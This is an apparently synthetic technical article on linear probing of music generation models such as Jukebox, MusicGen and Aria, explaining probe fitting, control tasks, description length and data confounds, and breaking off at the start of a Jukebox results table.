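# Linear probing of music generation models: what decodable pitch, instrumentation and harmony show

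## Music generation models and how a linear probe reads them

A music generation model is a neural network that produces music, as sound or as a list of notes, usually from a text prompt or the opening of an existing piece. Linear probing tests what information such a network holds while it runs. The researcher feeds the network many pieces whose key or instrument is known, stores the numbers it computes along the way (its activations), and fits a simple linear classifier to predict the key or instrument from those numbers alone. If the classifier succeeds on pieces it was not fitted on, the activations carry information about that property. The method comes from work on image classifiers, and researchers have applied it to music generators since about 2021.

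A model that receives twenty seconds of a piece in A major may continue it in A major, but the output alone doesn't show whether anything inside the model represents the key. The model could stay in key because part of its internal state marks the key, or because it favours notes that have been frequent so far, and the two continuations might sound the same. Probing examines the internal state directly. It is harder to determine how much a successful probe shows about the way the model generates music.

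### The musical properties

Most of the properties that researchers probe for are basic concepts in Western music theory. Western tuning divides the octave into twelve equal steps called semitones. Notes one or more octaves apart share a name and belong to the same pitch class, so the A at 440 Hz and the A at 220 Hz are different pitches in one pitch class. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin when both play the A at 440 Hz.

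Three or more notes played together make a chord. A, C♯ and E form A major, whose root is A, the note the others are stacked on, and whose quality is major. Lowering the C♯ by a semitone changes the quality to minor but keeps the root. Diminished (A, C, E♭) and augmented (A, C♯, E♯) are two other qualities common in the experiments.

A key describes a longer stretch of music. A piece in A major has A as its tonal centre, the note where phrases come to rest, and draws mainly on the scale A, B, C♯, D, E, F♯, G♯. The mode is either major or minor, so the twelve possible centres give 24 keys. Two minor keys are closely related to A major. Its relative minor, F♯ minor, uses the same seven notes around a different centre, while its parallel minor, A minor, keeps the centre and changes three of the notes. A plain count of notes therefore easily distinguishes A major from A minor but barely distinguishes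 it from F♯ minor.

Texture covers how many parts sound together, how densely, and how they relate to one another. A solo flute melody has one part, while a Bach chorale has four voices that move mostly in the same rhythm. Chroma features can be computed from any recording by a short program that adds up the energy at all frequencies belonging to the same pitch class, which gives twelve numbers for each moment. An A major chord gives high values for A, C♯ and E in any octave and on almost any instrument. Because this calculation doesn't use a neural network, chroma is a useful baseline to compare a probe against.

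### Three kinds of model

A second of CD-quality sound contains 44,100 samples per channel, and a four-minute song contains about ten million. That is far too many for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to process sample by sample. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) first shortens the sequence with an audio codec, a smaller network that cuts the waveform into short stretches and represents each by the index of the nearest of 2,048 stored vectors. The codec can also turn these indices, called tokens, back into sound. At the coarsest of its three levels, it produces about 345 tokens a second. A transformer with 5 billion parameters learns to predict each token from the ones before it, using a window of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 24 seconds, and two smaller models add the finer detail. To continue an existing song, as in the A major case above, the user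 encodes a segment of it and has the transformer append tokens.

MusicGen follows the same plan at a lower rate. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) describes a version whose codec produces 50 frames a second, with four tokens in each. The first token roughly approximates the frame, the second approximates the error that the first left, and so on. The transformer comes in sizes of 300 million, 1.5 billion and 3.3 billion parameters and receives the text prompt through separate attention layers. MusicGen delays each of the four token streams by one step relative to the one before, so a single position in the transformer combines tokens from four neighbouring frames. This affects how activations line up with moments in the music.

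Inside either transformer, every position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the current token. Each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into one score for each possible next token. In probing, an activation is usually this vector after one layer at one position. It has 4,800 numbers at each of Jukebox's 72 layers, and 1,024, 1,536 or 2,048 numbers in MusicGen, depending on the model's size. *Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) probes a smaller unit, the output of a single attention head in MusicGen, which has 64 numbers. Attention heads work in parallel within a layer and fetch information from earlier positions.

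Other transformers generate notes instead of audio. In *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance*, Bradshaw, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Aria, a model with about 650 million parameters, on some 60,000 hours of solo piano transcribed from recordings by software. Aria writes each note as three tokens: one for instrument, pitch and loudness together, one for start time, and one for length. An activation is again a residual-stream vector, here of 1,536 numbers, but each position now corresponds to one of a note's three tokens instead of a fixed slice of time. Tokenization discards any key declared in the source file, so any information about A major in Aria's activations must come from the notes. Some other models, such as MuPT, generate ABC notation, a text format with a header line that gives the key, so a key probe on such a model might succeed only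 because the activations retain information from the header.

Diffusion transformers generate music by removing noise from a whole clip over many steps. In *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024), an autoencoder compresses the waveform into latents, which are vectors of 64 continuous numbers, at 21.5 vectors per second. Generation starts with latents of pure noise, which a transformer of about one billion parameters denoises, conditioned on the text prompt, the desired duration and the current step. The newer *Stable Audio 3* (2026) keeps this layout but uses latents of 256 numbers. Activations in a diffusion transformer depend on the denoising step as well as the layer and position, so the same clip gives different activations at different steps. To probe such a model on an existing recording, one must first choose a noise level and add that much noise to its latents.

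With diffusion models, it also matters which network's output the probe reads. Ye, Zheng and Zang (2026), in *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes*, predicted the pitch classes sounding in each frame of piano music from Stable Audio Open's latents. Their probe reached an F1 score of 0.66 (a measure that accounts for both missed and false notes, where 1 is perfect), which fell only to 0.58 when they added noise stronger than any used to train the probe. But these latents are the autoencoder's output and the transformer's input, so the result establishes that pitch class survives compression but doesn't show what the transformer does with it. The probe was also a small convolutional network with hidden layers, so the result does not show that the latents encode pitch class linearly.

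All of these models have public weights, which probing depends on. Companies that sell music generation through a website or API return only audio, and Evans and colleagues noted that many text-to-audio models were available only in this way or without public weights. Researchers can still run listening tests on such models. Bradshaw and colleagues, for example, had listeners compare Aria's continuations with those of Suno 3.5, a proprietary system. But nobody outside Suno can record its activations, so the published probing results concern open models.

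### Fitting and scoring a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe on networks that classify images. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer and kept these classifiers from influencing the network. No layer can add information about the label that was absent from the input, yet on ResNet-50 the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The later layers had made the information easier for a linear classifier to use. Similarly, the waveform of a piece in A major contains enough information for a trained listener to identify the key, but no weighted sum of its samples gives it. A probe measures whether the network has put the property into a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

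Probing a music model starts with labelled clips. Some researchers use annotated recordings, while others synthesise their clips. For *Do music generation models encode music theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) rendered each of the twelve pitch classes in nine octaves on 92 instruments, so that a probe could not identify the pitch class from register or timbre. The researcher then runs each clip through the frozen model, whose weights do not change, and records the activations. The model does not need to generate anything at this stage, because a transformer that predicts tokens one at a time performs the same computation on a given piece as on its own output. It predicts the first new token from the activations at the last position of the prompt.

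Text given to the model with a clip could distort the results, since a probe might recover the genre from the word "jazz" in the prompt instead of from the audio. Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021) therefore set Jukebox's artist and genre fields to "unknown" in *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval*, and Wei and colleagues passed no text to MusicGen.

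Researchers next reduce the size of the activations, because the raw ones are unmanageable. For each second of audio, Jukebox computes 4,800 numbers at each of 345 positions in each of 72 layers, which comes to more than 10 gigabytes for a 24-second clip. Castellon and colleagues averaged over time, which left one vector per layer, or about a megabyte in all. They then kept only the middle layer, layer 36, so each clip became a list of 4,800 numbers. For a four-second clip, the smallest MusicGen produces 1,024 numbers at each of 200 positions in each of 24 layers, and averaging reduces these to 24 vectors of 1,024 numbers. Other researchers kept a single position instead of averaging. Koo and colleagues used the last time step of each clip, which everything earlier in the clip can influence. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026), in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers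 are Localized and Controllable*, used the last token of each bar in Aria.

The probe itself is one line. Write *h* for the vector that remains of a clip. For each class *c*, say each of the 24 keys, the probe has a weight vector *w_c* as long as *h* and a single number *b_c*, and it predicts

ŷ = argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c).

For each class, the probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. It predicts the class with the highest score. During fitting, the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to give the correct classes as much probability as possible. This problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and poor probe performance is unlikely to be an accident of training. The weights for class *c* form a vector *w_c*, which is also a direction in the space of activations.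 Experiments that try to change the key or chord from inside the model reuse these directions. For a quantity such as tempo, the probe is a linear regression, ŷ = w · h + b.

An MLP probe places a hidden layer between the activations and the answer. It can compute properties that the activations do not encode linearly, so its successes are weaker evidence about the model. The distinction is easy to miss in this literature. Castellon and colleagues let an automatic search choose between linear and MLP probes for each task, and Wei and colleagues used an MLP with 512 hidden units for their reported scores on Jukebox's and MusicGen's transformers.

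Scoring has to happen on clips that the probe has not met. A 24-key probe on Jukebox has 24 × 4,800 = 115,200 weights, while the key data of Castellon and colleagues comprised 1,763 recordings, and with that many weights a probe can fit its training clips perfectly and learn nothing general. Wei and colleagues fitted on 70% of their clips, used 15% to choose among settings, and tested on the remaining 15%. For classes the usual score is accuracy, the share of test clips that the probe labels correctly. For tempo it is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

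R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

If three clips run at 60, 120 and 180 beats per minute and the probe predicts 70, 120 and 170, its squared errors sum to 200. Predicting the mean, 120, every time gives a sum of 7,200, so R² is 1 − 200/7,200, or about 0.97. R² is zero for a probe that does no better than predicting the mean, and negative for one that does worse.

Accuracy means little without the chance level. Random guessing gets 8.3% right with twelve equally frequent pitch classes, and 5.6% with the 18 keys that occur in the chorales used by Silberschein and colleagues. Real collections are rarely balanced, so a better baseline is the score from always giving the same answer. In the dance music on which Castellon and colleagues tested key detection, answering "F minor" for every clip earns 15.0 points out of 100, on a scale that gives part credit for near misses. Three of the pretrained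 networks that they compared with Jukebox scored below this baseline, between 12.8 and 14.9, although those scores look like modest success when compared with random guessing among 24 keys.

A probe can clearly outperform a constant guess even if training did not put the information in the model. Alain and Bengio found that the randomly initialised layers of a digit classifier cut probe error from 8% to 2% before any training. Careful studies therefore add baselines such as chroma features, and control tasks with random labels.

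### What averaging over time keeps

Averaging is very common in this work, and a hypothetical model can illustrate its effect. The model's activation at each position has just two numbers, the first tracking how strongly an A sounds there and the second how strongly an E does.

| Clip | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then E | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
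| E, then A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A and E together, at half strength | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A for longer than E | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

Averaging makes the first three clips identical, so no probe, linear or otherwise, can tell from the average which note came first or whether the two sounded together. The average does preserve the proportions, as the last row shows. Brief events affect it only slightly. In a four-second MusicGen clip, an event that appears at only one position contributes 1/200 of the average.

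A linear probe can still identify a chord progression from averaged activations, even though averaging discards the order of positions, because a transformer's activation at one position can depend on all the earlier ones. If the imaginary model had a third number that was 1 wherever an E sounds after an earlier A, and 0 elsewhere, the first clip would average to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and a linear probe could separate them with a single weight. If a probe on averaged activations recovers the order of events, some network before the averaging step must have encoded that order in its activations at individual positions.

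For key the situation is nearly the reverse. A linear probe gives the same score whether one averages the activations first or scores every position and averages the scores:

w · h̄ + b = (1/T) Σ_t (w · h_t + b).

A probe on averaged activations therefore adds up small pieces of evidence from across the clip. If the activations encode only which pitch classes sound at each moment, a positive weight on C♯, F♯ and G♯ and a negative one on C, F and G will separate A major from A minor quite well. The probe could then decode the key even though no position in the model represented a key.

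### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe predicts it on held-out data better than suitable baselines do. It is used if changing that information inside the model, and nothing else, changes the output in the expected way. A property can be decodable without being used, because a model can carry information that a probe detects but no later layer uses. The probe may also do part of the computation itself, for example by summing pitch classes into a key. A property can also be used without being linearly decodable, if the model represents it in a form that no weighted sum of one layer's activations exposes. Showing that a property is used requires intervening on the model, by adding a vector to the activations during generation (steering), swapping in activations from another piece (patching), or removing the directions that the probe relies on (erasure). In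 Aria, Silberschein and colleagues could decode whether a chorale was major or minor with 82% accuracy. But when they pushed the activations along the probe's major-to-minor direction, phrases that would have ended on the major home chord ended on many other chords instead of consistently on the minor one.

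## Controls for probe capacity and for confounds in the data

No layer of a music model can hold more information about the pitch class than the waveform does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, built an argument about probes on this fact. They measured information as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where T is the label, R is the representation, H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen R. With twelve equally frequent pitch classes, H(T) is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, and a clean recording of a single note removes all of it. The data-processing inequality states that I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)) for any function c. Each layer is a function of the layers before it, so information about the pitch class can stay level or fall on its way through the network, but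 it cannot rise.

Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences give the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text. Music models lose some information because the codec discards detail and averaging over time discards more. In both cases, whether the information is present is of little interest. A probe measures how easily a certain kind of classifier can extract the information from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues called this ease of extraction and admitted they had no formal definition of it.

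In their own experiment, they estimated how much BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages and compared this with simpler word vectors that ignore context. BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than these, yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the languages because the probes had to learn from finite data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) attributes such mismatches to the theory's definition of information, which uses the true distribution of the data. Under that definition a larger training set adds no information, whereas what a real probe can extract depends on its training data.

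Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. That is right if the aim is to estimate mutual information. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, answered with an identity for the probe's loss:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The last term is the distance between p, the true relation of labels to activations, and q, the probe's approximation of it. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. In a music generator, every component of a later layer begins with a linear map of the residual stream, so a property that only a large MLP can extract is less likely to be one the model uses.

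### How much a linear probe can memorise

Linear probes can memorise too. Suppose a probe classifies a clip as major or minor by the sign of w · h + b, where h is the clip's vector of *d* numbers. If each training clip has a target *y*, +1 for major and −1 for minor, then setting w · h + b = y for every clip gives one equation per clip in d + 1 unknowns, the *d* weights and *b*. These equations have a solution for any choice of targets as long as there are at most d + 1 clips and they are in general position (no clip's vector, extended by a 1, is a weighted sum of the others). A linear probe can therefore fit up to d + 1 such clips perfectly under every possible labelling. For example, when d = 2, a straight line can split three points in any way unless they lie on one line, but no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The argument extends to 24 keys by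 solving the same system once per key, with target 1 for the clips in that key and 0 for the rest.

Jukebox's vectors have 4,800 numbers each, so the limit is 4,801 clips, well above the 1,763 recordings in Castellon and colleagues' key data. With one vector per recording, a linear probe could fit randomly assigned keys as well as the true ones, so its training accuracy would not show that the vectors encode key. Castellon and colleagues trained on 30-second windows, which give several vectors per recording. But windows from one recording share a key and resemble one another, so they constrain the probe much less than the same number of separate recordings would.

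Testing on new clips exposes this kind of memorising, unless those clips are so similar to the training clips that a memorised answer is still correct.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes gain from words that appear in both the training and test data. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for 45 parts of speech. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe might learn to identify the word "dog" and label it a noun without finding any part of speech in the activations. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can predict the tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

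On ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not improve the MLP's selectivity. Wei and colleagues trained their 512-unit MLP probes on music models with dropout of 0.5 and no weight decay. Similar probes had very low selectivity on ELMo, and Wei and colleagues reported no control task.

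Pimentel and colleagues objected that no probe can do better on a control task than a lookup table that returns the stored tag for a known word and the most common tag for a new one. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations make the words easy to tell apart, so control accuracy also depends on the representation.

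Pimentel and colleagues proposed randomising the representation instead of the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that the errors of the two methods differ only by irrelevant terms if the randomisation is perfect. They also reported that the methods agree closely in practice, but the rank correlations between the two across more than 10,000 probe settings were only 0.09 to 0.16. They defended the claim by noting that accuracy and cross-entropy, two ways of scoring the same control, correlated about as weakly. With correlations this low, the experiment is less convincing than the theoretical result.

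*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. Selectivity is most useful when researchers report the control accuracy beside the real accuracy and say what a memorising probe would have had to recognise. All the objections above apply when researchers treat selectivity as a single number to maximise.

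### Description length

Two probes may reach the same accuracy even if one needs ten examples to learn a property and the other needs ten thousand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that distinguishes them. The score is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver when both have the activations but only the sender has the labels.

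In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, where a label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent and continue. With *t₁* labels in the first block, the total is

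L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on the earlier blocks).

In an invented example, probes on two models predict which of twelve pitch classes each of 1,000 clips has. Sending every label without a probe would take 3,585 bits. On the first model, the probe assigns the correct pitch class a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 clips. The first 100 labels take 358 bits and the other 900 take about 137, for a total of 495. On the second model, the probe assigns all twelve classes equal probability until it has been trained on 800 clips, and then does as well as the first. Its labels need about 2,900 bits, even though both probes reach the same final accuracy.

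The variational version counts the bits for both the probe's weights and the labels, so a property that requires a complicated probe gets a longer code. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, Voita and Titov's MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code was longer for the random tags (267 kilobits) than for the real ones (163). Training also pruned the probe's hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags and to 214 and 137 for the random tags. Across ten probe settings for this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but their code was never the shorter one.

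Description length grows without limit as the dataset grows, unless the activations determine the labels completely (Whitney and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*), so a code length for 1,000 clips is a poor guide to one for 10,000. Whitney and colleagues proposed counting only the bits beyond what a predictor with a fixed, stated loss would need. The variational version can also overestimate badly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the variational bounds were often loose and the online ones much tighter, although Voita and Titov found that the two agreed (163 and 173 kilobits for the real tags above). The online version is easier to adopt for music because it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing subsets. Neither version detects a confound. If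 all the pieces in F minor in a dataset share a drum sound, a probe can use that sound to get a short code for F minor.

### A worked example with 108 notes

The single-note clips of Wei and colleagues cover 12 pitch classes in 9 octaves, which makes 108 notes, each played on 92 instruments. Suppose a linear probe on MusicGen's activations classifies the pitch class correctly in 95% of test clips (an invented score). The probe may have learned the pitch class of each of the 108 notes separately, so this score doesn't establish that the model represents A independently of octave.

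A control with random labels can test whether such a lookup is possible. Each of the 108 notes gets a random label from 1 to 12, which stays the same on every instrument, so the A at 220 Hz may get label 7 and the A at 440 Hz label 2. One probe predicts the pitch classes and another predicts the random labels. Both are trained on 64 of the instruments, tuned on 14 more and tested on the remaining 14, and chance is 8.3% for both. If the random-label probe also scores about 95%, the activations identify each note regardless of instrument, and a linear probe can attach any label to it. This is easy if the clips of one note cluster together, because the probe then only has to sort 108 clusters. By the separability result, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 1,025 points even in the smallest MusicGen, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions.

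A model may treat notes an octave apart as the same pitch class (octave equivalence) even when control accuracy is high, because its activations could encode both the individual note and its pitch class. Training the probe on eight octaves and testing it on the ninth can distinguish this case from one where the activations encode only the individual note. A probe that has merely memorized a label for each note has no labels for the notes in the ninth octave.

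| Imaginary model (invented scores) | Pitch class, unseen instruments | Random labels, unseen instruments | Pitch class, unseen octave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks each of the 108 notes separately | 95% | 94% | 8% |
| Marks the pitch class but not the octave | 95% | 27% | 93% |
| Marks both the note and the pitch class | 95% | 94% | 93% |

If the activations don't distinguish the nine As, a probe does best by giving them all their most common label. With nine random draws from twelve labels, that label covers about 2.4 of the nine on average, which gives the 27% in the middle row. Selectivity separates the second model from the other two, but only the test on the unseen octave shows that the third also has octave equivalence.

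A probe's results on an unseen octave should be compared with results from the same split on a plain spectrogram, because notes an octave apart share overtones. An A at 220 Hz has overtones at 440, 660 and 880 Hz, and the first and last of these are also As. Any representation that resembles a spectrum will therefore make notes an octave apart look somewhat alike. Each octave should be used once as the test octave, since a probe might succeed on an octave that lies between its training octaves but fail on one above or below them all. Silent clips in the extreme registers should be removed first, as the synthesiser has no sound for 88 of the 9,936 combinations of note and instrument. If all 88 fell in one octave, they would make up 8% of its clips.

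Wei and colleagues did not mention grouping clips by instrument or octave when splitting the data for their classification tasks. If the split was random, nearly every test note would also occur in training on dozens of other instruments, so the probes could have reached their pitch-class scores by memorizing the pitch class of each note. They used a stricter split for tempo, training on the middle 70% of tempos and testing on slower and faster ones.

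### Confounds in the data

A control task addresses memorisation, but a probe can also succeed by relying on another property that correlates with the label. In recordings, double basses play low notes and piccolos high ones, so an instrument probe may rely on register, and a register probe may rely on timbre. The best remedy is to cross the factors, as Wei and colleagues did by rendering every note on every instrument. They also started each tempo clip at five random offsets, so that a probe could not infer the tempo from the position of the first click. Where crossing is impossible, researchers can limit the comparison to notes that both instruments play, such as the A at 440 Hz for a flute and a violin.

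Wei and colleagues combined twelve roots, four qualities and three inversions on 92 instruments, keeping all the chords near middle C. This design is adequate for probing chord quality across roots, but it confounds root with pitch height, because each root lies at roughly one height. A probe could also classify quality by memorizing individual chords, since there are only 144 different chords and each recurs on many instruments. Training on eleven roots and testing on the twelfth would rule that out.

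Key tends to correlate with genre and artist. A producer may release several tracks in the same key with the same drum machine, and a probe that recognises the drum machine will then get the key right. Splitting by artist, so that no artist has tracks in both training and test data, removes this shortcut. Castellon and colleagues split their key data by artist into training and validation recordings. Windows or edited versions of one recording must also stay in the same split.

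A control task can measure the size of such a shortcut if it is built around the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language model's internal state, copied from a step in its reasoning, will lead to the right answer. States from early steps succeed more often, so a probe might score well by detecting the step. One control gives all states at the same step a single random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the step. The other shuffles the true labels among states at the same step. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the shuffled control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 on the two models, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The same controls could be applied to musical key by replacing steps with artists, and either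 giving each artist a random key or shuffling the true keys among each artist's tracks. The random-key control requires artists who appear in both training and test data, because a probe cannot predict a random key for an artist it has not seen.

Including every piece in all twelve transpositions breaks the link between tonal centre and genre, because each genre then contains each tonal centre equally often. For note-based models, transposing only requires adding a constant to the pitches. Audio is harder, because pitch-shifting software leaves traces that depend on the size of the shift and that a probe could use. Synthesizing new audio from the transposed notes avoids this problem. Transposition doesn't balance the mode, since a minor piece remains minor in every copy. If most of the metal in a collection is minor, the probe can still use distorted guitars to predict the mode.

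When classes are uneven, a probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a majority-class baseline, such as always answering "F minor" on the dance music. Averaging the accuracy over classes also helps. If 70% of the clips are minor, always answering "minor" scores 70% overall but only 50% on this average.

Synthetic clips are easier to balance, but they can introduce artefacts. Wei and colleagues generated the sounds of all 92 instruments with one soundfont, a library of sampled sounds. Soundfonts often cover several neighbouring notes by playing one recorded sample at different speeds, so any noise or vibrato in the sample speeds up as the pitch rises. A probe could use this change in speed to predict pitch, and it would work equally well on new clips from the same soundfont. Testing the probe on a second soundfont or on recordings of real instruments would help check for this.

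### Baselines for the model, and the choice of layer

Hand-designed features provide a baseline for what simple signal processing can achieve. Castellon and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both used chroma and MFCCs, which compactly describe the shape of the spectrum and reflect timbre more than pitch. Such features can match a generator's performance. On single notes, chroma scored 0.954 and Jukebox 0.951. A generator that only matches chroma on pitch class may still represent pitch class, but the probe result is not evidence that the model adds anything beyond chroma.

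Input size affects these comparisons. The chroma summary that Castellon and colleagues used has 72 numbers and the Jukebox layer has 4,800, so a probe on Jukebox has far more capacity to memorise. Researchers can reduce both inputs to the same size or run control tasks on both.

Probing the codec's output separates what the transformer contributes from what audio compression already provides. However, averaging over time removes most of the order of events from codec frames, though not necessarily from a transformer's activations. If a probe cannot identify chord progressions from the averaged codec output, the frame-by-frame output may still have contained them. For the hand-designed features, Wei and colleagues kept some information about how the features changed by adding their spread over time and the differences between successive frames.

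An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Random layers mix their inputs without destroying the information in them, so a probe may do well on them, particularly when they have many dimensions. Hewitt and Liang reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, against 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. Judged by accuracy alone, training added almost nothing to the second layer. But the second layer's selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words. Voita and Titov found a similar pattern in a larger dataset, where random layers lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7% but lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

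A random baseline for a music model would keep the trained codec and randomise the transformer, as Voita and Titov kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. Neither Castellon and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues reported this baseline, so their scores do not show how much of the decodability comes from training the transformer and how much from its architecture.

Picking the best layer can also inflate a score. If a probe's true accuracy were 50% at each of Jukebox's 72 layers and the test set had 200 clips, chance would move each measured score by about 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 72 scores would be about 58% on average. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Choosing the layer on validation data and then scoring it once on the test data avoids the problem. Castellon and colleagues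 compared Jukebox's layers by validation performance. Wei and colleagues took the layer with the highest probing score and did not specify the split. For their single notes this can matter little, since 15% of the clips is about 1,490 and chance moves a score near 95% by only half a point. Their time-signature set has just 1,200 clips, 15% of which is 180, so selection could add a few points there.

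### When a probe fails

All these controls guard against reading too much into a high score. A low score can also mislead, because the probe's labels may define the property in terms that the model does not use. The clearest example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players alternately place black and white discs on 64 squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves and then tried to read the position from its activations. MLP probes could predict whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly, so the model seemed to encode the board non-linearly.

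Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black or white to whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then achieved high accuracy by layer 4. As a baseline, they included a probe on a randomly initialised network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with the relative labels succeed even on a single-layer version of the model.

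If *m* is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and *s* is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the disc is black when m × s = +1. If the activations hold *m* and *s* as separate directions, a linear probe can read either one, but no weighted sum of the two gives their product, because the four combinations form a square whose opposite corners share a label. An MLP probe can compute the product, so the success of the MLP probes reflected a calculation that the probes could do themselves.

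Chords allow the same mistake. A C major chord is the home chord in C major, the fourth-degree chord in G major and the fifth-degree chord in F major. A model might represent a chord by its degree, meaning its distance from the tonal centre, because the degree better predicts what comes next. The root is then the tonal centre plus that distance in semitones, modulo 12. If every distance occurs equally often in every key, neither the distance nor the key alone helps predict the root. A linear probe will then not get the root right in every case, even when the activations encode both linearly. If a layer encoded only the degree, an MLP probe would fail too. An audio generator has to produce sound at definite pitches, so the absolute pitch must be recoverable somewhere before the output, though not necessarily at the layer or position that the researcher probed.

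When a linear probe for the chord root fails, a researcher can fit linear probes for the degree and the key to the same activations, and try an MLP probe for the root. If the MLP succeeds under strict splits and the linear probe does not, the labels may be in the wrong frame. Each new set of labels is another chance for a probe to succeed by accident, so a frame found this way should be tested on fresh clips. A single failed probe rules out only the combination of labels, layer and probe type that the researcher tried. Failure across frames, layers and unaveraged positions is better evidence that the model does not encode the property linearly.

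## Jukebox on recorded music: key, instrument tags and the choice of layer

Researchers in music information retrieval, the field that builds software to label and search recordings, often have only a few hundred labelled pieces for a task, so they reuse features from a network trained on a larger dataset. In the first probes of a large music generator, Castellon and colleagues tested whether Jukebox, which was trained to continue 1.2 million songs, could supply such features. They wanted the highest scores a small classifier could reach, so they included MLP probes in their search.

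"Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval" used the averaged activations of Jukebox's layer 36 as input for four tasks: detecting the key of electronic dance music, tagging 25,860 clips from the MagnaTagATune collection, classifying genre and predicting emotional response. For each task, the paper tested 216 configurations, half of them linear probes and half MLP probes with 512 hidden units, and kept the one with the best validation score. It does not report which kind was selected, so any of the test scores below may come from an MLP probe. Only its comparison of layers used linear probes throughout.

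Five other inputs went through the same procedure. Two were hand-designed features, chroma and MFCCs. Two came from convolutional networks trained to predict tags, mostly genre tags, from audio. The last came from CLMR, a contrastive model trained to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one recording and different vectors to different recordings.

| Input to the probe | Numbers per clip | Key (weighted score) | Tags (AUC) | Tags (average precision) | Genre (accuracy) |
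|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma | 72 | 56.5 | 77.6 | 18.5 | 32.8 |
| MFCCs | 120 | 14.6 | 85.8 | 30.2 | 44.8 |
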